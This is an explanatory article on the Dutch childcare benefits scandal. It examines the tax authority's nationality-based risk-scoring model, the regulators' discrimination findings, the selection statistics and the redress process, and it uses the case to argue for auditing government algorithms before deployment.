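# The Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a precedent for auditing government risk-scoring models before deployment

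## The childcare benefit, the scandal and the idea of an audit before use

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) is a political scandal over the tax authority's treatment of parents who claimed help with childcare costs. Between about 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused thousands of them of fraud or made them repay large sums over small errors. The branch responsible was Toeslagen (the benefits office), which grants, pays, checks and reclaims benefits and later became a separate agency, Dienst Toeslagen. From 2013, the office used a self-learning risk-classification model to pick childcare benefit applications for a civil servant to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. In 2020, the national data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

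The scandal has become a common example in arguments for testing government algorithms before deployment. Its value as an example depends on how much of the harm came from using the model, which is hard to judge without knowing how the benefit works.

### How the benefit turns errors into debts

Parents in the Netherlands pay a childcare centre or a childminding agency, and the state covers part of the bill if every parent in the household works, studies or follows a civic integration course. Around 2021 the state covered between a third and 96 per cent of the hourly rate, depending on the parents' combined income and the number of children. It did so up to a maximum hourly rate and for at most 230 hours per child per month. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to the regulator's 2020 report.

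Parents need the money when the bill arrives, months before anyone can know what they will earn that year. The office therefore pays every month on provisional figures and settles the account after the year has ended. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), a letter to parliament, describes the monthly payment as always an advance, because the parent's entitlement depends on things that change, such as current income, and is not yet final.

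Suppose a couple's childcare costs €1,000 a month and their expected income entitles them to 80 per cent of that. They receive €800 a month, or €9,600 over the year. One of them then gets a better job, and at settlement the correct share is 70 per cent, or €8,400. They owe €1,200 that they have already spent on childcare, though their only mistake was not reporting the change in time. The system is designed to recover overpayments like this. In the scandal years, however, a missing signature or an undeclared change in income could cost a parent the whole €9,600.

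Childcare benefit is one of several payments of this kind. More than six million households rely on the agency for help with the costs of children, rent or health care, and it expected to pay out about €22 billion in 2025. It can set a debt on one benefit against payments on another, so a family that owes childcare money may also receive less rent support. The ministry accepts that nobody can fully prevent reclaims within the present system, and it does not expect a large reform soon. Meanwhile, the agency offers gentler repayment terms, with 24 monthly instalments as standard or a personal plan based on what the household can afford.

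An office that pays first and checks later has a strong reason to choose whom to check. Staff cannot read every application closely, and each month a wrong payment continues adds to the parent's eventual debt. An early check could in principle help the parent, but whether it did depended on how the office responded to a mistake.

### From the law of 2005 to the inquiry of 2024

The general law on income-dependent benefits dates from 2005. It had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules where the result would be unreasonable.

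In 2013 the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed the "Bulgarian fraud". A gang had encouraged people from Bulgaria to register briefly at a Dutch address and claim health care and housing benefits retroactively. By the time the tax authority checked, they had left. More than 800 people had obtained about €4 million this way since 2007. The fraud did not involve childcare benefit, and the sum was tiny compared with the benefits budget, but the political reaction was fierce. The responsible state secretary survived a motion of no confidence with little support beyond the governing parties, and the lower house demanded stricter fraud prevention. Within weeks senior officials had formed a fraud management team. Later that year the team set up a unit, the CAF, to look for childcare centres and childminding agencies that helped parents commit fraud. Parents could come under scrutiny through the CAF's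 search for such agencies or through the risk-classification model, which came into use the same year and scored individual applications.

The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, was the first outside authority to describe the result. In August 2017 he published a report on 232 parents affected by a single CAF investigation, criticised the office's harshness and recommended compensation. Little happened until September 2018, when RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* took up the case. In October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, abandoned its earlier support for the strict approach and held that the office could weigh proportionality case by case.

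In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the handling of the benefit had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. A second, much broader parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy and public services generally, reported in February 2024 under the title *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). Its criticism extended to parliament and the courts.

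The tax authority's own staff had seen the problem much earlier. Sandra Palmen, then an in-house lawyer, reported in 2017 that the office was acting unlawfully, but policy did not change. She is now the state secretary in charge of redress.

### Redress at the end of 2026

About 69,500 parents had asked for redress when registration closed at the end of 2023. The fullest account of the outcomes is in Palmen's answers to questions from the lower house, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), dated March 2026. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Each receives at least €30,000. After a full assessment, about 60 per cent got exactly that amount, and the average was around €40,400. By then the government had spent about €6.9 billion of the €11.6 billion made available for the whole operation. Roughly a quarter of the money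 spent went on these basic payments to parents.

Recognising the victims was also error-prone. The first quick test failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted. Other parents may have been compensated wrongly. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relayed a newspaper investigation that arrived at this figure, which the government rejects as incorrect and incomplete.

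Most of the remaining work is compensation for damage beyond the basic payment, such as a lost house or a failed business. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), sent to parliament in July, reported more than 20,000 such claims by 1 June and projected about 26,000 in total. By March, only about 3,300 parents had completed this stage. The ministry estimated that the original committee would have needed at least another ten to twenty years to clear its queue, so the government is steering parents towards faster routes that rely largely on standard amounts. It still aims to have compensated everyone financially by the end of 2027, which would take roughly a thousand or more decisions a month from the summer of 2026. The newest route, MijnHerstel, had produced about 75 signed settlements in its first six months.

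The courts have tried to speed up redress but have largely failed. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the redress organisation 17,937 times to decide within a set period, and it missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases, according to the answers to the Tweede Kamer. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that penalty payments, the sums an authority owes for each overrun, no longer worked as an incentive. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported in August that the district court of Gelderland would still impose them, following the district court of Midden-Nederland.

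The most recent development is a ruling published on 25 November 2026, in which the district court of The Hague held the Dutch state liable for harm to the children of one mother from whom the office had reclaimed benefit. *Rechter oordeelt* (Van Arendonk, 2026) reported that the office had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight years and that the mother twice lost her home. She later got nearly €200,000 back, all of which went to her debts. Her three children had each received €6,000 or €8,000 under a statutory scheme, which the state argued was enough.

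*Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, published by Blik op nieuws, quotes the court's reasoning at length. The state had already accepted liability towards the mother, but the rules it broke in her case exist to protect the parent as applicant, so her children could not rely on them. The judges instead relied on an unwritten duty of care. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, public authorities must weigh the interests of any child their decisions affect. These children depended on the family income. The office kept demanding more money back and deducting it from new childcare payments and other benefits, and the resulting "snowball effect" pushed the family into severe hardship that the state could have foreseen.

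This interim judgment is narrow. The court has not fixed any damages, sees signs that other problems in the family also played a part, and has urged the two sides to settle. It stressed that the case was exceptional and does not make the state liable to every affected child. Even so, three members of parliament put questions about it to the government on 3 December (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The court's treatment of foreseeability is relevant to audit design. It considered how a series of decisions, not just each one alone, would foreseeably affect the people who lived with the consequences, including some who had never applied for anything.

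### Scoring, discrimination and the power to stop

Risk scoring means giving each case a number that estimates how likely some problem is, and using that number to decide which cases get attention. For example, a tax office might rank a thousand returns by their expected error and examine the top fifty. The score determines who gets a closer look, even if it doesn't determine how much tax they owe. That closer look can be a burden in itself and may lead to further consequences.

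A proxy variable is an input that is correlated with a protected trait but does not name it. A model that uses one can treat groups differently without receiving any data on the trait itself. Postcode is a familiar example, because a model that uses it can select one ethnic group more often than another in a city whose neighbourhoods differ by ethnic origin.

The law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is unjustified different treatment on a protected ground, such as sending applicants for an extra check because they are foreign. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An extra check for anyone with less than five years at a Dutch address could qualify if the office could not show why it needed the rule. An auditor can often spot direct discrimination by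 reading the list of inputs, but finding indirect discrimination takes more work because someone has to count who is selected and judge whether the reason for the rule is good enough.

An impact assessment, which is easily confused with a pre-deployment audit, is a written analysis of the risks a system poses to people's rights, usually done by the organisation itself. An agency might note that its model uses family and income data, identify a risk of bias and promise that a human will make the final decision, without ever running the model. A pre-deployment audit is a documented test of a system's purpose, data, behaviour and consequences, done before the system is applied to real people, whose results can stop the system from being used. The same agency might run the finished model on last year's applications, compare how often it selects people from different groups, and cancel the launch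 if the gap exceeds a limit set beforehand.

Much of the Dutch record consists of reviews done after the harm. The Ombudsman, the regulator and two parliamentary committees all established important facts, and without them there would probably have been no compensation. But the regulator reported seven years after the model came into use. Late reviews also depend on whatever evidence survives. In its July letter, the Ministerie van Financiën conceded that the old mail records cannot show whether a given parent was wronged, because they record only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. Palmen's 2017 warning came earlier than most of the outside reviews, from someone who knew the office well, but it failed because nobody was required to stop anything in response.

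The definition therefore includes both timing and authority, but an audit that meets it can still miss the source of harm. A test of only the model's scores could pass a system whose main danger was the debt collection that followed, and no audit of a model could have protected parents whom the office identified by other means.

Five Dutch systems help to separate these possibilities. The benefits office's 2013 model used nationality as an explicit input. The student grant checks run by DUO, the government agency for student finance, and Rotterdam's welfare model both relied on variables correlated with origin. Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, before deciding whether to adopt it. The fifth system is an algorithm that the benefits office has run since 2022, after the scandal had given it strong reason to be careful.

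## How the tax authority's risk-classification model scored applications

Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office ran its risk-classification model shortly before it paid out childcare and rent benefit. Most public knowledge of the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and from documents the finance ministry released at the end of 2021, after parliament had asked for the model itself.

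The office's director told the regulator that the model was meant to catch errors while payments were still provisional, so that parents would not face a large bill after the year ended. In 2013, however, officials had presented it as one of the measures against systematic benefit fraud, according to a research report published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate. A later government summary for the Tweede Kamer lists both aims. The same ranking could serve either aim, but a civil servant reviewing a file should treat a parent who has made a mistake differently from a suspected fraudster.

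### Training on past decisions

Staff built the model in 2013 from a list of indicators and a set of old applications that colleagues had already judged correct or incorrect. An indicator was a fact about the applicant or the childcare, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The software searched for statistical links between these facts and the judgments. The Ministerie van Financiën explained in a letter to parliament of 26 November 2021 that the model used only the indicators that helped to separate correct from incorrect applications, each weighted by how well it did so.

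The office kept adding new examples and recalculating, so the weights and cut-off values could change from month to month. In a second letter, dated 8 December 2021, the Ministry of Finance acknowledged that the model measured only correlation. Nobody had established beforehand that any indicator had a causal link with errors.

The examples were far from a random sample of parents. At first, most came from applications that staff had already checked by hand, and some were corrected cases from the forerunner of the FSV, a register where the tax authority recorded signals of possible fraud. The office later added the outcomes of checks triggered by the model and outcomes for people on a watch list, whose every application or change went to manual review for a long time.

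The office knew the outcome only for cases that someone had chosen to check, so its earlier suspicions influenced what the model treated as typical of an error. Mistakes in applications that nobody checked were never used as examples of errors. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. Over the years the office also reviewed some randomly selected applications, which should have reduced the distortion, but the ministry did not say how many.

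Many of the applications labelled "incorrect" in the training examples had nothing to do with fraud. Under the strict approach of those years, officials could reject a whole application because the parent had left even a small part of their own contribution unpaid. The ministry also admitted that the office sometimes failed to record documents properly and then wrongly corrected the parent's benefit. The outcomes of such reviews went back into the training examples, so the model ranked applications by how closely they resembled ones the office had rejected or corrected.

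### From points to a ranking

Each round of training produced a scorecard, a table of the indicators and the points assigned to their possible values. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight of these scorecards, dated between March 2016 and April 2019. The model used several dozen indicators, and some values lowered an application's total because they were typical of correct applications.

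On a hypothetical scorecard with three entries, living more than 10 kilometres from the childcare centre adds 6 points, paying a small contribution of one's own adds 9, and having a single child in care subtracts 2. A parent who meets all three conditions scores 13, and one who meets only the last scores −2. The real model expressed the total as a risk score between 0 and 1, though the regulator's report gives no formula for the conversion. The average risk score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

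The indicators also affected one another, so the model did more than add them up. The ministry's December letter gives the example of two people registered at one address. They might be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children, and the second is unusual for someone claiming childcare benefit. The model therefore linked the number of people registered at an address to the number of children living there.

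The ministry concluded from this that nobody could say how much a given indicator had affected the scores over the years. If staff removed one, the weights of related indicators would shift. That is a good reason not to read too much into a single line of a scorecard. But someone with the training data could still estimate an indicator's effect by retraining the model without it, scoring the same applications again and comparing the two rankings.

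The regulator recorded two accounts of how the office chose applications for review. A member of staff said reviewers received the 100 applications with the highest scores each month. In a written statement, the office said that in principle it reviewed every application scoring above 0.8, then added the highest-scoring applications below that. The ministry later wrote that the number of applications reviewed depended on how many reviewers were available. If that number was fixed in advance, a parent's chance of being checked depended on other applicants' scores that month as well as her own.

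The office did not check every application with a high score. It skipped those that had not changed, those it had recently checked, and those for which it was already handling an objection.

### What happened to a selected application

The officials who reviewed selected files saw neither the risk score nor the indicators behind it. One advantage was that they could not defer to a high score, but they still knew that the system had picked the case. They did not know which possible error to look for and could not tell the parent what had prompted the check. Some asked for a few documents, while others wanted complete evidence covering a longer period.

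The Ministerie van Financiën later treated this as a design fault. In a letter of 7 December 2021, it described a planned replacement without learned weights, which would let reviewers focus on a specific possible mistake and tell the applicant what it was. The office had begun a trial on 500 rent benefit applications that September.

Selection for review could harm parents before anyone had found a mistake. The office delayed its decision on a new application until a reviewer had dealt with it, which took one month and sometimes several. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the wait could put applicants in financial difficulty. Parents who already received the benefit kept their existing payments but had to wait for any increase they had requested. If the review went in the parent's favour, the office paid the arrears with the first payment.

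The office also used the scores for more than picking files. The tax authority told the regulator that the CAF, the unit that looked for fraudulent childcare agencies, used them to see whether a tip involved many high-risk applications. The ministry later wrote in its December 2021 letter that the CAF had not used the model to decide whose applications to examine. In April 2022 the government corrected this in another letter and called the wider use worrying (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The accounting firm PwC (2023) later found that the office had reused parts of the model in other selection rules, including one for large benefit payments, and in a model for predicting problematic reclaims.

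### The citizenship indicator

One indicator recorded whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and it counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score, but the model did not distinguish among other nationalities.

The office had two immediate reasons for including nationality in the model, according to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021). One was the "Bulgarian fraud", and the other was a pattern of errors in foreign students' applications for rent benefit. Neither concerned childcare benefit. According to the ministry's letter of November 2021, staff also had the broader impression that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. That could have been a reason to help them, and the office did later improve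 its explanations and publish some in other languages.

In 2013 the deputy National Ombudsman questioned the indicator, and the office explained how it worked. The deputy then concluded that the risk rules, though not discriminatory in design, could be discriminatory in their effects, but the office kept the indicator.

The records do not show exactly how long the indicator was in the model. The tax authority told the regulator that it had used the indicator since 2013, but it had not documented any training of the model before March 2016. The regulator could therefore confirm the indicator's use only from March 2016 to October 2018, so its finding of a violation covers about two and a half years of a model that ran for more than six.

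The regulator reproduced the indicator's entry on the scorecard of May 2018:

```
av_nationaliteit   1, _MISSING_, _UNKNOWN_    8
                   0                         -1
```

The printed extract has no key for the codes 1 and 0. The two groups' scores differed by nine points, but it is impossible to tell whether that was a lot without the rest of the card. The model gave applicants whose value was missing or unknown in the population records the same points as those coded 1.

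The office's director stressed that lacking Dutch nationality was never enough for a high score, which always required a combination of indicators. This is true of most scoring models, but a single indicator can still matter, because when reviewers check only the highest-scoring applications, a few points can decide which of two otherwise similar ones they select.

The tax authority removed the nationality indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority attributed this to better public information and an improved application form. The ministry added that the model had by then been given more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Neither cited a judgment that using the indicator was wrong. The authority kept it in the rent benefit model, where it still had slight predictive value, until April 2019.

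The regulator found that the model did not single out people with dual nationality, although accounts of the scandal often say it did. The model treated an applicant with Dutch and Turkish nationality the same as one with only Dutch nationality. The confusion is understandable, because the regulator also found that the office had unlawfully kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities in its payment system, which listed two nationalities for 1.4 million people in May 2018. Staff also requested such data in manual fraud searches, which were separate from the model.

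### Why the regulator found the indicator unlawful

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like the Dutch law it replaced, allows a public body to process personal data when it needs them for a public task. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, accepted that paying and checking childcare benefit is such a task, and that the benefits office needs to know applicants' nationality to decide whether they are entitled to it. The dispute was over using nationality to decide whom to check.

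To count as necessary, a use of data must be proportionate to its purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way of achieving that purpose. The indicator failed on the second requirement. Nationality alone does not settle whether a foreign applicant is entitled to childcare benefit, because residence status matters too. The regulator worked through the combinations:

| Applicant | Meets the nationality and residence conditions? | Did nationality raise the score? |
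|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without another nationality | Yes | No |
| EU, Norwegian, Icelandic, Liechtenstein or Swiss national, registered with a Dutch municipality | Yes | Yes |
| The same nationalities, not registered | No | Yes |
| Any other nationality, with a valid residence permit | Yes | Yes |
| Any other nationality, without a permit | No | Yes |

A German mother registered in Utrecht met these conditions just as a Dutch mother did, but her nationality added to her risk score. The regulator proposed an indicator based on the middle column, which would record whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU national registered with a municipality, or another foreigner with a valid residence permit. This would have been more informative about entitlement and less dependent on nationality. The office already received nationality and residence status from the population register, so it would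 have needed no new data, but it never tried combining them.

This alternative identifies people who fail the residence conditions, whereas the office was trying to predict errors of every kind, including wrong incomes and wrong childcare hours. If applicants without Dutch nationality made more of these mistakes, the combined indicator would not have captured that. This gap does not justify the office's use of nationality, because the authority had to prove that the distinction was justified, and the minister later conceded that the nationality indicator had no proper objective basis. But because the alternative does not cover every kind of error, the regulator's decision gives limited guidance on a harder case, in which an agency can show that nationality predicts errors and that no other input predicts them equally well.

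The regulator then asked whether the use was discriminatory, which would also make it unfair under data protection law. It applied four tests:

- The two groups must be sufficiently comparable. Both consisted of people applying for childcare benefit, and they differed only in whether they held Dutch nationality.
- The authority must have treated them differently. The model did so by adding to the risk score of applicants who were not Dutch.
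- The difference must have put one group at a disadvantage. Applicants without Dutch nationality had a greater chance of a manual check, and the regulator did not require proof that anyone had lost money.
- There must be no reasonable and objective justification. The office had none, because a less intrusive indicator was available.

The regulator found discrimination on grounds of nationality but did not establish racial discrimination, a narrower finding than many summaries suggest. EU law gives extra protection to special-category data, including data that reveal ethnic origin. The regulator decided that nationality did not qualify here because people of many ethnic backgrounds hold Dutch nationality, and the office had not combined the field with others, such as country of birth, that would reveal someone's origin. It also found no evidence that the office had intended to distinguish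 by ethnic origin or could have foreseen that the model would do so.

Amnesty International revived public debate about the model on 26 October 2021 with its report *Xenofobe machines* ("Xenophobic machines"), which presented the scandal as a case of discrimination through the unregulated use of algorithms. A month later, the Ministerie van Financiën emphasised in a letter to parliament that the indicator recorded only whether someone was Dutch and took no account of any other nationality. This is correct and rules out the claim about dual nationality, but it does not refute the regulator's finding. The office used people's nationality to fill in the indicator, and sorting them into Dutch and non-Dutch distinguishes between them by nationality, even if all foreigners receive the same score.

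The regulator also classed the model as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in this case how likely the applicant was to have made an error. The GDPR has a stricter rule for decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulator held that this rule did not apply, because an official reviewed each selected application and decided on the benefit. It gave only brief reasons, and did not separately consider whether the rule covered holding back a payment, which could happen before an official had reached any conclusion.

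### The false statements and the fine

The regulator could have learned about the indicator while the office was still using it. In April 2017 it received a tip that the office was recording second nationalities and checking foreign applicants more often, and it received a similar one in July. When the regulator raised the matter with the tax authority, the director-general replied on 18 July 2017 that the authority held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality as a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks.

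Both statements were wrong. The regulator later obtained a scorecard from August 2017, the month after that reply, that still included the indicator. The benefits office corrected the record only in April 2019, during the regulator's first inspection visit and six months after the indicator was removed from the childcare model.

The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, counted the false answers against the tax authority when it set the penalty. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (25 November 2021) fined the finance minister €2.75 million: €1 million for the citizenship indicator, €1 million for using nationality in fraud searches, and €750,000 for storing second nationalities. The normal maximum for each violation was €750,000, but the regulator moved to a higher category for the two discriminatory uses. It could consider only the period from January 2016, when it gained the power to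 impose such fines.

The minister had already accepted the findings. In its letter of 7 December 2021, the Ministry of Finance repeated its apologies to parents and said it would not contest the fine.

### The other indicators

Parliament asked to see the model itself. The ministry replied that it could not turn software into readable documents and instead sent more than seventy related files, without guaranteeing that the set was complete. The files include a work description from March 2014 and a 75-page data protection impact assessment, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021).

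The office's management adopted that assessment in March 2021, almost eight years after the model had come into use. The model had selected its last application in November 2019, when the office moved its reviewers to a backlog of objections and complaints. Managers shut it down permanently in July 2020 because the office had not adequately described the privacy risks or the measures to reduce them. The ministry admitted that earlier evaluations had examined the technical workings, the reviews and the yield, but had given too little thought to the model's purpose and overall results.

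The released documents show that many of the model's childcare indicators described a family's circumstances, including income, existing benefit debts, the applicant's age, the number of children and whether the applicant had a partner. Others described the childcare, such as whether the family used a childminder and how far away the childcare was. The model did not use family ties between people.

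The parent's own contribution often strongly affected the score, because reviewers had found more errors among parents who contributed little. A small contribution is partly a sign of a low income, because the subsidy falls as income rises. If benefit debts also increased the score, a parent who had once faced a reclaim, even a mistaken one, would have been more likely to be checked again.

In November 2019, at the request of an advisory committee on benefits, the office examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from an arbitrary month of that year. Single parents, people in urban areas and people with household incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented, as were families with several children in care, many childcare hours or a long distance to travel.

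Applicants without Dutch nationality were also overrepresented, even though the office had removed the citizenship indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. Some of the remaining indicators may have acted as proxies for nationality, or these applicants may have more often had features actually associated with errors. A list of high scores is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The ministry attributed part of the overall pattern to demography, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias in the way the model worked and the office used it.

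## Who was checked, and how much of the harm came from the model

The benefits office's own review of 1,000 high scores covered a single month. In September 2022, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights), which rules on discrimination complaints, published a far larger count in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. Since December 2020, dozens of parents had asked the College whether the office had treated them differently because of their origin. They had little evidence. According to the study's public summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the office did not explain in its letters how it had selected a file, and administrative courts mainly examined the written reasons for a decision.

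### Selection by origin in 2014 and 2018

The Institute obtained data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and in 2018 (664,036). Many of the complaints concerned 2014, and 2018 was the last full year before the Council of State abandoned its support for the strict approach.

Recipients counted as of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside Dutch nationality, or had come to the Netherlands after 1 January 1989. Everyone else counted as of Dutch descent, including people with only Dutch nationality who were born in the Netherlands to immigrant parents.

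The Institute examined four forms of checking: the risk-classification model; a simple rule called HOTHOR, from the Dutch for "high benefit, high risk", which picked out large payments; the CAF's group investigations of childcare agencies; and questions and manual corrections when the office settled the year's account. The table gives the percentage of each group that each form of checking reached at least once, as reported by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, and selection ratios calculated from those percentages.

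| Form of checking | Dutch descent, 2014 | Foreign descent, 2014 | Ratio | Dutch descent, 2018 | Foreign descent, 2018 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-classification model | 0.33 | 2.69 | 8.2 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 5.7 |
| High-benefit rule | 0.48 | 2.63 | 5.5 | 0.61 | 2.13 | 3.5 |
| Group investigations | 0.07 | 1.05 | 15.0 | – | – | – |
| Checks at final settlement | 10.37 | 16.56 | 1.6 | 17.82 | 21.17 | 1.2 |
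| Any of these | 11.03 | 21.38 | 1.9 | 18.33 | 23.02 | 1.3 |

The Institute mostly used odds ratios, which compare the odds of selection rather than the shares selected. These are slightly higher, at 8.39 for the model and 16.10 for the group investigations in 2014. The widely quoted finding that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected comes from the bottom row for 2014. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* presented it as a finding about fraud accusations, but most people in that row had only faced questions at final settlement.

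The model has a high ratio but flagged few people. The study does not give the size of the two groups, but its percentages imply that roughly one recipient in eight was of foreign descent in 2014, because the overall rate must be the same however the recipients are divided. On that estimate, the model flagged somewhat over 3,000 people that year, about half of them of foreign descent. The group investigations reached about 1,000 people, and checks at final settlement reached nearly 60,000. The model's figure may overstate the number of reviews, because it counts everyone who received a high-risk mark, and the office did not review every application with a high score.

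The same percentages limit how much of the inequality can be attributed to the model. In 2014 the overall gap between the groups was about 10 percentage points. The model flagged 2.69 per cent of parents of foreign descent, so switching it off could have closed at most about a quarter of that gap, and only if none of those parents would have been checked for another reason. PwC found that the office had reused parts of the model in a rule for large payments. Counting everyone selected by that rule as well raises the maximum to about half. These figures treat every check as equal, although a letter asking about childcare hours is a much smaller burden than a fraud investigation.

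The citizenship indicator treated people with dual nationality as Dutch, so it could not have raised their scores. Yet in 2014 the model flagged 1.43 per cent of them, more than four times the rate for people of Dutch descent. The rate for people without Dutch nationality was higher still, at 3.83 per cent, which fits with the indicator having raised their scores. But much of the difference by origin must have come through other inputs or through real differences in the applications, so an auditor who only deleted the nationality field would have left much of that difference in place.

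### What the figures can prove

The data cover every recipient in both years, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gaps. The Institute did its analysis at the tax authority's premises, using the authority's laptops. The authority reviewed the code but did not see the interpretation beforehand.

The Institute examined whether type of childcare, the applicant's sex or the number of children could explain the gaps, taking one factor at a time and combining all forms of checking. None of them did, and the study does not explain why the gaps arose. Among parents who used only a childminder in 2014, for example, the office checked 7.9 per cent of those of Dutch descent and 19.2 per cent of those of foreign descent. The gap was similar for men and women, and for small and large families.

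The Institute called this a first, rough analysis. It did not account for income, single parenthood or how often each group had actually made mistakes. Income matters most here, because poorer households receive larger benefits and the high-benefit rule selected large benefits. Low-income households were also overrepresented among the model's high scores, so income may explain some of the difference by origin. That would change what an agency has to fix, though the difference could still amount to indirect discrimination.

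The unexplained gap was enough to shift the burden of proof in a discrimination complaint. European courts accept statistics as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination if the difference is substantial, or smaller but persistent. The Institute judged the difference substantial for the model, the high-benefit rule and the group investigations, and smaller but persistent for the checks at final settlement. The office then had to prove, in each case, either that the difference had nothing to do with origin or that the office had a good enough reason for its methods.

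The Institute ruled that the office had not shown its hard approach to be necessary, because it had not proved that milder means would not have been enough. In later cases the office no longer contested the claim of indirect discrimination. Answers to parliament in the 2024–25 session, published by the Tweede Kamer, concerned six complaints that the Institute had upheld. In every case published up to then, the Institute had found indirect discrimination on grounds of race, but not direct discrimination. *A Colonial Echo* (Vos, 2025), an opinion piece in the *Curaçao Chronicle*, reports a first finding of direct discrimination on 3 July 2025. Vos describes the treatment as deliberate, but direct discrimination does not legally require intent.

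These rulings concern race, whereas the data protection regulator, applying a different law, had found discrimination only by nationality. In Dutch equal treatment law, race includes descent and national or ethnic origin, and it is the only ground on which the Institute can judge complaints about social benefits. The Institute acknowledged some doubt about whether EU law is as broad, because two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice can be read as requiring that a particular ethnic group be disadvantaged, not foreigners in general. But the Institute said the Dutch legislature had meant to offer more protection than the EU minimum.

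### Nationality searches, group investigations and the fraud register

Staff also used nationality directly, without any scoring. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treated this as a separate violation, finding in 2020 that the office had not needed nationality to look for organised fraud and had discriminated by using it. When staff followed up a suspicion, they would request a spreadsheet of the parents concerned. From 2013 they asked as standard for each parent's first and second nationality, any date of immigration and the date the parent had received a citizen service number. An employee then went through the list. Employees did not record their findings in a structured way in 2013, but from 2014 they wrote up their analysis with advice on whether to investigate further.

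In 2013 staff also asked for a query involving nationality to be run every month. In another case, a signal about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led the office to search for all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. The search covered at least 40 times as many people as the signal did, and most of them were connected to it only by nationality. Testing the risk-classification model would not have uncovered this search, because an employee with database access could run it without the model.

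In the group investigations, a tip or an irregularity drew the office's attention to a childcare agency, and the office then examined the parents who used it. A parent could come under suspicion even if nothing in her own application was unusual. Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, described a childminding agency where the office had stopped the benefit of half the parents, almost all of foreign descent. In 2016 the agency discovered that the tax authority was keeping the parents' second nationality in an Excel file. In its 2022 answers in the Tweede Kamer, the government acknowledged that several investigations concerned agencies whose owners or clients had particular backgrounds.

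If an agency mainly serves one community, investigating all its clients will produce a large difference by origin even if the original tip was sound. This may partly explain why the group investigations had the highest ratio in the Institute's table. The CAF also consulted the model's scores in these investigations, but each investigation started with an agency.

The third route was the fraud register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). According to a draft report of October 2021 by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the tax authority used it from 4 November 2013 until 27 February 2020. Entries ranged from unverified tips to established fraud. When an employee added someone, the software showed how many times that person was already listed. According to an internal assessment, one hit meant nothing, but two could be a reason to investigate. Two unverified tips could therefore be enough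 to prompt an investigation.

Nearly 250,000 people were in the register. An entry could lead to manual checks of later applications or to the refusal of a personal repayment plan. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens found that, among people who received childcare benefit in 2014, 7.8 per cent of those of foreign descent appeared in the register at some point, compared with 1.6 per cent of those of Dutch descent. The College could not tell whether the childcare application had caused the entry.

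The system's developers involved nobody who knew data protection law. A quick privacy scan in April 2018 found problems with security, retention periods and purpose. In November 2019 an internal assessment concluded that the register broke the law and had to be phased out, but the authority switched it off only after journalists asked about it in February 2020. In April 2022 the regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million over the register, nearly €1 million more than the combined fines for the three nationality violations.

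### How a small error became a large debt

The damage came from what the office did when it found, or thought it had found, a mistake, rather than from the check itself.

If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the costs, the office could deny them the benefit for the whole year. The general benefits law then required the office to recover the whole overpayment. Until October 2019 the Council of State considered this policy lawful, so parents who appealed had little chance of winning.

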